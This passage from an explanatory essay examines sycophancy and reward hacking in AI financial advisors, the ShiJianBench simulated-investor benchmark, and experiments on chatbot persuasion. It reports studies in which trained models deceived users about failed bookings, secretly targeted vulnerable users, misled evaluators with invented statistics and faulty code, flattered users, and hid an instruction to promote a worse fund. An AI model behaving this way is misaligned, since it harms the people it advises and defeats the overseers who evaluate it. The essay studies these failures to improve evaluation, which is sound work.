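Now suppose that quality and charm conflict, perhaps because warnings make advice better but less pleasant to read, and that their covariance is −1.5. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the covariance of quality with the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Each extra point of score now predicts a loss of a quarter-point of quality. If the values follow a bell curve and the developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of answers, those answers differ from the average as follows:

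| Relationship between quality and charm | Score | Quality | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +3.9 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| Covariance of −1.5 | +2.5 | −0.6 | +3.1 |

In both cases the developer sees a large improvement in the score. The developer would need a separate measure of quality to find out that the second set of answers is worse than average.

The same arithmetic shows how weakening one reward signal could do serious damage. If the developer counts quality twice, the covariance of quality with the score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the variance is still 2, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter-point gain in quality. Cutting the weight on quality from 2 to 1 turns that gain into an equal loss. Quality rises with the score only while its weight is above 1.5. Starting from 2, two changes that each lower the weight by 0.4 would therefore pass if tested separately, but together they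 would lower it to 1.2 and quality would fall. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's changes may have combined in a similar way.

The example covers only the choice between existing answers. Training can also produce new kinds of answers that raise the score in ways the developer did not foresee.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Some months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown that training on user approval can lead a model to deceive users. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded,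 or tried to talk them out of travelling. Similarly, clients of an AI financial advisor often can't see whether it compared the fees on two funds.

In another task, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. A company that read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none of the affected users. Standard tests of sycophancy did not reveal the problem either, because the model's scores were no different from those before training.

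Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, but it can know a lot about its users. An AI advisor could infer a lot about a client from account balances and past conversations. However, language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded. The results show that training on user feedback can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

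### Convincing answers and correct ones

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on human raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automated judge in their place. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

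| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge trained on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, judge trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' quick checks.

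A later review of the code gives good reason to doubt the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The automated judge had not seen the stories. With the full stories, a newer model and a few other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. They also accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

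This flaw is relevant to financial advice. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize one, the model can only learn to sound right. A client who rates investment advice without knowing much about investing is in the judge's position. Having the advice rated by someone who has read the client's file and understands the products is like giving the judge the story.

### Long, confident and flattering answers

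Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were long, assertive or flattering. Automated judges can pick up these biases from the human ratings used to train them. In a 2023 case they describe, researchers trained a model using scores from a judge that had been trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

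General-purpose LLM judges can also fail to identify harmful conversations. In tests by Williams and colleagues, they flagged open encouragement of drug use or violence but often missed subtler manipulation, such as steering a user away from a booking.

An advisor could exploit these biases without saying anything false. Suppose one reply explains in two sentences why the flat buyer should keep her deposit in a savings account. Another recommends an all-share portfolio in 400 words, with headings, accurate figures on long-run returns and praise for her confidence. A judge who treats length and polish as signs of care will prefer the second.

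Users notice a model's agreement less easily than the length of its answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study by Cheng and colleagues of advice on personal conflicts, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI equally objective, perhaps because the sycophantic answers supported users in neutral, academic language and rarely stated outright that the user was right.

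In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the default version had no special instructions. All four were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version with 8.7%.

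Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default, and scored lower for trust and respect. But its instructions affected its manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The accuracy figures also come from a separate test, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. In a second study, on writing emails, the final drafts were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback.

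### When the question is about money

Financial tests give mixed results, depending on what the user reveals. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked eight models questions with known answers about companies' financial reports. In some runs, the user disputed the model's answer and proposed a different one. In others, the model received invented details about the user's beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for three models on one of the two question sets.

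| Model | No user information | User proposes another answer | Conflicting preferences | Same preferences, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |

Open disagreement lowered accuracy less than a profile that only hinted at what the user would like to hear. For each of the eight models, at most half of the answers on this question set acknowledged the profile's influence. The last column shows results when a second language model removed the biasing details before the question was answered, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The effect was less consistent on the other question set, where Opus 4.5 did as well with the conflicting preferences as without them.

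Filtering is harder for an AI financial advisor because it needs the client's preferences to recommend anything. A client's enthusiasm for technology shares can reasonably influence which fund the advisor suggests, but it should not affect what the advisor reports about the fund's fees or past losses. An evaluator can test this by changing only the client's enthusiasm and checking whether the reported facts change.

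The models did much better when the danger was obvious. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), Powdthavee ran 3,360 conversations in which an investor asked one of seven models about a legitimate, risky or fraudulent investment. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' warnings about the riskiest schemes averaged 4.64 when the investor was already enthusiastic and 4.57 when neutral. When the investor pressed further, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. None of the models initially endorsed a fraudulent investment. For comparison, 1,201 people took the advisor's role, and 13% to 14% of those shown a fraud endorsed it.

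These people were not professional advisors, and the models' resistance may partly reflect general caution, since the models also endorsed safe investments less often than people did (44% against 78%). The flat buyer's problem is also different, because a share fund is a legitimate product that is wrong for her, and nothing about the fund itself would trigger a fraud warning.

A model may also favour someone's interests when nobody has expressed an opinion or given feedback. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut its investment spending. A cut could lift the year's income just enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, while those that reported to an outside auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%.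 The gap is only weakly significant, and some models showed no such effect. Still, a company that earns more from some funds than from others should test whether its advisor favours those funds, even if it never trains on client ratings.

### What the defences achieve

So and Imas also tested simple remedies on some of the models. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and should not influence its recommendation reduced the effect by 81%. A general instruction to disclose conflicts reduced it by about a quarter, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no reduction. Developers can give the more specific instruction only for conflicts they have thought of.

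Controlling for style means estimating how much a feature such as length raises a judge's scores and subtracting that amount. If a judge gives half a point for every extra 100 words, the 400-word reply to the flat buyer scores 1.6 points more than an equally good 80-word reply, and the evaluator can subtract the difference. The correction is unfair to answers that are longer because they include necessary warnings. It also doesn't remove the points an answer gains by agreeing with the user. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Cheng and colleagues found that the influence of sycophantic advice came from the endorsement itself and that a warmer tone did not change it.

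There is better evidence for checking outcomes directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, accuracy improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. In financial advice, the reward can be based on software checks of whether the arithmetic is right, the quoted fees are accurate and the flat buyer's deposit will be available in twelve months. It should not be based on the portfolio's return, which depends too much on luck.

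A held-out measure is a test that developers keep out of training so that the model can't learn to pass that particular test. It stops being held out if the training data resemble the test. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to their training data, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the total in some runs. The models did better on published safety tests but behaved almost as badly with users as they did without the added examples.

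A company also needs more than one held-out test of sycophancy. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the strongly agreeable version was the most likely to abandon a correct answer, but the default version was the most likely to praise a piece of work more after the user had said they liked it. A company that ran only the praise test would have ranked the strongly agreeable version as slightly less sycophantic than the default.

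Another option is to have an LLM judge remove bad conversations from the training data. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch.

Expert raters did notice that something was off with OpenAI's update, and OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. But experts need enough time to judge well. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, but they had limited time and accepted many wrong answers. A financial planner with three minutes per conversation might do no better.

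In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may suit a general chatbot, since users can tire of flattery. With a financial advisor, it also gives the market more time to influence the rating.

### What approval is good for

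Users' approval still has some value as a measure. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and users are the best judges of whether an explanation confused them or made them uncomfortable. They also reward flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings rose as answers went from critical to mildly supportive, then fell as the answers became sycophantic. Neither of Naveed and Fain's agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the default. But the default was already quite sycophantic, so users may reject only flattery that goes beyond what they are used to.

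Approval may also matter because people ignore advice they dislike. Suppose following a recommendation would leave a client £1,000 better off. If 30% of clients follow a blunt version and 50% follow a friendlier one, the friendlier wording raises the average benefit from £300 to £500. A third version flatters clients by recommending what they already wanted, which costs each person who follows it £500. If 80% follow it, clients lose £400 on average, although this version would probably get the best ratings.

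The evidence that friendliness makes people follow advice is thin. The personal arguments in Rahman and colleagues' study changed many more rankings without improving the advisor's ratings, so advice can be influential without being better liked. Researchers at MIT are testing when a supportive manner helps people make decisions, but they have no results yet. LaMontagne reports that they distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, where it only adds reassurance or praise. The distinction is useful because an advisor could reassure the flat buyer about waiting a year without changing its estimate of how much she could lose in shares.

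User approval is therefore safer for choosing between acceptable answers than as part of a total score, where high approval can offset bad advice. A company could first reject every answer that fails a suitability check, then reward the remaining answers that users like best. For the flat buyer, the check would reject the all-share portfolio, and the company would reward the clearest and kindest explanation of why she should stay in cash.

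## Simulated investors and automated judges: the ShiJianBench test

Developers who reject unsuitable answers and then ask users which of the rest they prefer need many conversations, and people are slow and expensive raters. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 to have 107 people hold 909 conversations with AI maths tutors and writing assistants. A conversation took more than 20 minutes and cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task. With a language model playing the user, it cost about 10 cents. Developers can also reuse the same simulated users to test later models.

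The consequences of financial advice take years to appear, which gives developers another reason to test advisors in simulation. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors trading through five years of Chinese fund-market history with help from eight advisors, and used language models to grade the advice. The advisors with the highest grades did not produce the best results for investors, and a fixed set of rules did at least as well as those advisors.

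### Four motives and one decision a day

Each simulated investor contains four sub-agents, which are language models with different instructions. The Sentinel concentrates on protecting capital, the Hedonist on possible gains, and the Socialite on what other people are doing. The Executive combines their proposals. On each trading day, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. Each sub-agent receives the information that bears on its motive, such as recent losses for the Sentinel and rising prices for the Hedonist.
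2. Each proposes a probability for every possible action, including buying, selling, holding and consulting the advisor. It adds a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The sub-agents challenge the weakest assumption in one another's reasoning and may revise their proposals.
4. The Executive averages the proposals, giving more weight to confident ones. Strong disagreement makes the investor more likely to hold or to consult the advisor.
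5. If the investor consults, it writes a question and reads the reply, which changes its beliefs. The day then ends with a trade or a decision to hold.

Suppose only the Sentinel and the Hedonist matter, with equal weight, and the investor must either sell or buy. The Sentinel assigns an 80% probability to selling with a confidence of 0.9, and the Hedonist assigns an 80% probability to buying with a confidence of 0.3. Selling scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 and buying scores 0.42, so the probability of selling is 0.78 / 1.20, or 65%. If a reassuring message from the advisor lowers the Sentinel's confidence to 0.3, the two actions become equally likely.

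The formula for the effect of a message is:

new belief = λ × old belief + (1 − λ) × signal extracted from the message

When λ is 0.9, a message moves the investor's belief a tenth of the way towards what the advisor said, and when λ is 0.5, halfway.

The investor also has a memory, in which each sub-agent stores what it observed, what the investor did and how the investment turned out. Moods change daily, while slower traits such as risk aversion change in periodic reviews, so a bad loss can affect decisions long afterwards. The advisor sees the conversation, the account and the client's profile, but not these internal values.

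### The same investor with and without advice

Gong and colleagues run each investor through the same market history twice, once with the advisor under test and once without useful guidance. They start both runs from the same account and use the same simulator settings. The advisor's effect on any result, such as the average daily return, is the uplift:

uplift = average over investors of (result with the advisor − result without the advisor)

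One ShiJianBench example is a cautious investor with 200,000 yuan, 65% of it in funds, who wants more cash but is afraid of selling just before prices rise. The advisor suggests selling in two steps. The investor sells 25,000 yuan of funds that day, which lowers the invested share to 52.5%. In the run without guidance, the same investor does nothing, so within the simulation only the advice can explain the difference.

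Nobody can run this comparison on a real client, who either gets the advice or doesn't. The comparison also removes much of the market noise, because a crash hits both runs. With that noise, telling two advisors apart by their returns could take 400 years. Luck still matters because there is only one market history, and a cautious advisor will look skilful if that history contains a long fall. Gong and colleagues repeated every comparison five times, but always with the same history. They also scored a falling, a flat and a rising period separately. DeepSeek V4 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all three, which makes it less likely that one kind of market decided the ranking.

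ShiJianBench simulates 27 investors, one for each combination of three risk profiles, three levels of financial literacy and three levels of wealth. When averaging results, Gong and colleagues weight the risk profiles by their shares among real users: 5% conservative, 53% balanced and 42% aggressive. The design omits age, income and time horizon. The flat buyer would enter the test as an aggressive investor in the wealthiest group, which starts at 200,000 yuan. The advisor would learn of her deadline only if the simulator happened to include it in her messages.

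### What the 0.884 combines

Gong and colleagues adjusted the investor simulator until its overall behaviour resembled that of real fund investors. They used 80% of the anonymized records of 7,199 people for the adjustment and compared the finished simulator with the other 20%. The agreement score, which combines four measurements, was 0.884.

| Measurement | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of portfolio risk across investors | 0.869 | 20% |
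| Extra buying on days of unusually large market rises | 0.716 | 15% |
| Extra selling on days of unusually large market falls | 0.790 | 15% |
| Realism and logic of the investor's side of the conversation, graded by GPT-4o | 0.968 | 50% |

The weighted average of the three behavioural scores is 0.80, and the high dialogue score raises the total to 0.884. Even the behavioural scores need interpretation, because each is 1 minus the ratio of the relative error to a threshold that experts chose. A score of 0.716 means an error of 14% if the threshold is 50%, but 28% if it is 100%.

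Testing the simulator on the remaining 20% of users is good practice, but it is an easy test here because Gong and colleagues split the users into two groups with a similar make-up that lived through the same market. Averages over about 5,800 people and about 1,400 similar people will be close, so a simulator that fits one group will almost certainly fit the other. Data from a later period or from investors in another country would be a harder test.

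Half of the 0.884 comes from a language model's ratings of dialogue, and such ratings can be badly wrong about realism. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, used GPT-4o-mini both to simulate customers of a telecoms helpdesk and to grade conversations. It gave its own simulated customers 4.98 for coherence and real customers 4.52. When 16 volunteers compared conversations without knowing their origin, they ranked GPT-4o-mini's as the least realistic. Real customers ramble and contradict themselves, so a near-perfect coherence score may indicate that a simulated customer is unrealistic.

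Gong and colleagues checked GPT-4o's realism grades against human grades, and the two agreed about as well as two people do. They also removed each of seven simulator components in turn and readjusted the rest. Each removal lowered the score to between 0.72 and 0.76, so the elaborate design does improve the fit. The same group of advisors led in all of these versions.

### How the advisors are scored

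An advisor gets zero if a judge finds a serious violation in any conversation. Violations include promising returns, urging unsuitable risks, inventing facts, pressuring the client and asking for passwords. In one of the paper's cases, a panicking investor has 90% of the account in one risky fund. The advisor tells the investor to put in the remaining cash and guarantees that the losses will be recovered. The simulated investor obeys. Without the zero-score rule, that would have counted in the advisor's favour as a sign of influence.

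For advisors that pass, the score is:

total = 0.7 × investor outcomes + 0.2 × business value + 0.1 × judged content

Investor outcomes combine the increase in returns (60%) with the reduction in the largest fall (40%). Judged content is GPT-4o's assessment of the advice, weighted 30% for accuracy and 70% for personalization. Business value covers influence over the client (30%), whether the client is still active after 90 days (35%), and how much money the client deposits and how long it stays (35%).

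Satisfaction counts only as part of influence, where it has the same weight as how often clients carry out the advice. It therefore makes up 3% of the total (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5). The paper defines satisfaction as a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't explain how the simulated investor arrives at it.

### Better advice on paper, similar results for investors

Gong and colleagues tested five language models and three advisors that follow fixed rules. Of the rule-based advisors, one only states facts about the market and the account, one adds general warnings, such as advice to diversify, and the personalized one also applies suitability rules to the client's profile and portfolio. All eight advisors passed the compliance gate.

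| Advisor | Judged content | Investor outcomes | Business value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 80.98 | 64.09 | 50.23 | 63.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.69 | 64.08 | 50.75 | 62.68 |
| GPT-5 | 68.17 | 64.10 | 50.43 | 61.77 |
| Personalized rules | 56.28 | 64.85 | 50.34 | 61.09 |
| Fin-R1 | 51.04 | 58.66 | 51.13 | 56.39 |
| FinGPT-MT | 41.71 | 58.88 | 50.83 | 55.55 |
| General warnings | 20.84 | 60.49 | 48.38 | 54.10 |
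| Facts only | 15.37 | 60.99 | 48.67 | 53.96 |

The three leading models differ by almost 13 points on content but by only 0.02 on investor outcomes. Investors did worse with Fin-R1, a small model trained for financial reasoning, than with the advisor that only states facts, even though Fin-R1 scored 51 for content and the facts-only advisor scored 15. A company that chose its advisor by reading the conversations would have learned little about how investors fared. Gong and colleagues conclude that good responses don't guarantee proportionally better outcomes.

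DeepSeek leads the personalized rules by 1.92 points. Its content score contributes 2.47 points to that lead, while the rules are 0.55 points ahead on everything else combined. So the language models beat a simple program in this test only because GPT-4o preferred their answers. That preference may still matter, since clients need explanations as well as decisions, but the lead isn't evidence that the models made investors better off.

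Gong and colleagues tested several other sets of weights, including one that gave business value no weight and one that weighted all three parts equally. DeepSeek and Claude remained first and second each time, but every set gave content a weight of at least 10%. If the total included only investor outcomes and content, the personalized rules would overtake DeepSeek once content counted for less than about 3%. They also ranked the models by single parts of the score, but left the rules out of that comparison.

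The table doesn't show whether any advisor was better than no advisor, because Gong and colleagues convert the uplift into a score from 0 to 100 with constants that the paper's formulas leave as symbols. All eight advisors helped if an uplift of zero corresponds to a score of 50, but Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT did harm if it corresponds to 60. The table also gives no spread for the five runs, so the gap of 0.75 between the personalized rules and GPT-5 may be noise. Reporting the uplift in yuan, with a margin of error, would settle both questions.

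### What suits the seller

Fin-R1 had the worst investor outcomes and the highest business value. FinGPT-MT, the other model trained for finance, had the second-worst outcomes and the second-highest business value. For the five language models, the ranking by business value is almost the reverse of the ranking by total score. Gong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.14 between the two, but the correlation calculated from the averages in their results table is −0.8.

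Some measures of business value can work against the client. When the flat buyer withdraws her £40,000 to pay the deposit, the advisor loses points because money has left the platform. An advisor that persuaded her to postpone the purchase would score higher. An advisor also earns a higher influence score when clients follow its recommendations, whether or not following them is in the clients' interest.

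The total score handles this conflict by averaging two sets of weights: an investor's, which gives business value no weight, and a platform's, which gives it 40%. In that total, an advisor can make up for losing one point of investor outcomes by gaining 3.5 points of business value.

The conflict made little difference in this test. Business scores ranged only from 48.4 to 51.1, a gap that changes the total by about half a point, and the two leaders still ranked highest when business value was given no weight. The danger would grow if a company trained an advisor to raise the total. A firm has good reasons to track retention, but it should report it separately from the score that is supposed to measure the client's interests.

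### How well the judges agree with experts

GPT-4o graded both sides of the conversation. Gong and colleagues compared its grades with those of human annotators, after experts had settled the annotators' disagreements. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| What was graded | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement between GPT-4o and the final human grades |
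|---|---|---|
| Client's logic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Client's realism | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Advisor's compliance | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Advisor's accuracy | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Advisor's personalization | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These figures are respectable for automated grading and much better than the moderate agreement Ross and Lo found between two judges of investment explanations, but they are probably somewhat inflated. For the client's side, Gong and colleagues refined GPT-4o's instructions on 300 human-graded conversations and then measured agreement on the same 300. For the advisor's side, one appendix describes a similar procedure, while another reports the same figures as a comparison with held-out grades.

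The compliance kappa of 0.80 matters most, because a single violation disqualifies an advisor. People agreed almost perfectly about violations, so vague criteria don't explain GPT-4o's mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the graded conversations contained a violation. GPT-4o would then have missed 18% of violations if its misses and false alarms were equally common, or 31% if all its errors were misses. The true figure may be closer to 31%, because all eight advisors passed, and frequent false alarms would eventually have disqualified even a faultless one. A company could have people read a random sample of the conversations that passed to look for missed violations.

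Personalization makes up most of the content score, but it is the quality a judge is least able to assess. GPT-4o awards full marks when the advisor uses at least three facts about the client and the advice clearly changes because of them. It scores each conversation separately, so, like the judges in Ross and Lo's experiment, it can't check whether another client received much the same advice.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their results depended on using GPT-4o as the judge. Content scores from other companies' models correlated at 0.91 with GPT-4o's, and rewording the instructions changed little. The scores were almost unrelated to answer length, so GPT-4o seems to have avoided the common bias towards long answers. It also rated two competitors' models above GPT-5, which has the same developer as GPT-4o. These checks make it unlikely that the ranking is a quirk of one model, but they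 can't rule out a bias that language models share.

### Reacting to a market and reacting to a sentence

The agreement score describes how a population of investors behaves when prices move, but an advisor's uplift depends on how an individual investor reacts to what the advisor writes. None of the three behavioural measurements records what a real person did after reading a message. Two simulators could match all three equally well while one had a λ of 0.9 and the other a λ of 0.5, and the same warning would affect their investors very differently.

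The real users' records can't settle this because they contain no matching conversations with and without advice. Gong and colleagues accept that their estimates hold within the simulation and do not replace tests on real investors. Unlike a chatbot that merely plays a client, their simulator records each simulated investor's beliefs, so anyone can see why that investor sold. But a real investor might have reasoned differently.

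Predicting individuals is hard even with far more information about them. "Digital twins" are language models that imitate a particular person using that person's answers to hundreds of questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of twins that predicted people's further answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered twice. But the twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.629 for random answers, and did not significantly outperform twins given only a person's demographic details. They may have been reproducing what is typical of a person's age and background. Gong and colleagues' 27 investors each represent a type of investor, so the test can at best show how an advisor affects types of client.

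### Can a simulated user report satisfaction?

Dou and colleagues compared ratings from simulated conversations with people's ratings of the same assistants. The simulator received a profile of each person, including how they wrote and responded to feedback, and a language model then rated the assistant. The table shows the rank correlations for the best simulator on each task.

| Ratings compared for | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
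|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of similar conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine whole assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The abstract reports the middle row. The first row is low partly because people's ratings are noisy. When two people each discussed the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and 41.9% of the pairs differed by more than one point out of ten. No simulator could predict such ratings well, so an evaluator shouldn't use a simulated rating to decide whether a particular client was satisfied.

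The 0.37 for writing assistants is more troubling for a company choosing between products. People rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, and Microsoft's two Phi-3 models clearly lower. The simulator identified the weak ones but could not rank the good ones correctly. Competing financial advisors are likely to resemble those seven more than the bottom two.

Simulated users also tend to inflate an assistant's scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers of the same airline and shop assistants. The models were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-5.1 also rated conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part in them,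 by 18% of the scale overall and 55% for how human the assistant seemed. If every advisor's scores are inflated equally, the ranking doesn't change, but the scores are too high.

The choice of simulator can also change a score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant the same and changed only the model that played the customer, and the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company could therefore raise its advisor's score by picking an easier simulated client. The simulated customers also represented some people better than others, with results off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An advisor that passed such a test could still serve some groups of clients badly.

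Judges that only read the outcome have similar trouble. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of a personalized research report its user would dislike. The models had the same background material as the user and some worked examples, but did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Training simulators on real conversations may help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators matched the human ratings in Dou and colleagues' data better than simulators given only instructions. In the helpdesk study, people could hardly distinguish real customers from those played by a very small model trained on the company's own conversations. However, the four specially trained simulators in Zhou and colleagues' test resembled people less than the best general models did. None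 of these studies concerned investment advice, where clients have their own money at stake.

### Testing the simulator on people

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks, to see whether the ranking holds. To apply this to satisfaction, a company could ask a few hundred clients to rate two advisors that its simulated clients had ranked far apart.

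ShiJianBench would need a test of how people respond to advice. A company could show real investors the same imaginary portfolio after a fall in the market, then give half a warning from the advisor and the other half a neutral message. It could compare the share who sell in each group with the simulator's prediction. If the simulator predicts that the warning raises selling from 20% to 35%, a test with about 135 people in each group would detect an effect of that size four times out of five. The company could then set λ to match what people did.

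## Judging advice by what investors do next

Instead of simulating how people react to advice, evaluators can record what investors do after a conversation and compare it with a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advisor. Investors' choices are a poor standard on their own because they include mistakes, as the *Conv-FinRe* benchmark showed. But if researchers know in advance which choice is better, they can see whether advice moves people towards it or away from it.

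### Two funds and one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built an experiment around such a choice. Of the 3,700 people in their final sample, 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisors or a bank. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, in each of six rounds and chose one amount to invest in an index fund every round. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictional index. Provider A charged 2 units on every contribution and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

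final value = (contribution − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both providers, so it doesn't affect which one pays more. Leaving growth out, an investor who contributes 40 units a round gets 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 from A and 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 from B. An investor who contributes 100 gets 89.2 from A and 91.2 from B. B pays more than A once the contribution exceeds about 67 units.

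Economists call the worse fund dominated because it pays less in every possible outcome. An evaluator can therefore grade the choice without knowing how much risk the investor likes, which avoids relying on investors' unstable answers to questions about risk.

### What the chatbot could do in three sentences

Some investors chose without advice, while others first exchanged messages with a chatbot or a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had access to the investor's contribution and both providers' fees. Greubel and colleagues told it to promote one randomly chosen provider and not to reveal this instruction. It could write at most three short sentences per reply, and investors most often sent only one message.

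One version introduced the chatbot neutrally. Another presented it as the bank's and told investors that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus based on the investor's choice. Human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider they had to promote.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
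| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| People working as financial advisors | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| *No advice* | *63.7%* | *63.7%* |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. A test of the model's ability would not have revealed this danger. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better provider for 1,000 random contributions, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time.

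Mentioning the bank's bonus had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, investors who knew about the bonus chose correctly 0.8 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The disclosure didn't say how large the bonus was or which choice would earn it. A more specific disclosure, such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you choose Provider A", might have made investors more suspicious.

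A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) describes the AI as more persuasive than human financial advisors throughout. This claim is well supported for the participants with no training as advisors, but the evidence is weaker for the professionals. Only 200 professionals took part, and the chatbots' 3.6-point lead over them when promoting the worse fund could easily be due to chance.

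Bad advice misled even investors who usually chose well on their own. Among those who contributed at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did after the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among investors who contributed less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because they looked for the lower management fee and ignored the commission. The neutral chatbot raised this to 74.4% when it promoted the better fund.

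The stakes were tiny. At the experiment's average index growth, picking the wrong provider cost between almost nothing and about 9 pence, depending on the contribution. People might check a chatbot's claims more carefully before investing £40,000, but real products have more fees and conditions, so checking would also be harder.

### Satisfied customers of the worse fund

After choosing, investors rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. The neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot averaged 3.98 and 3.76. Better advice therefore raised satisfaction, an effect that the laboratory study by Takayanagi and colleagues had too few participants to establish.

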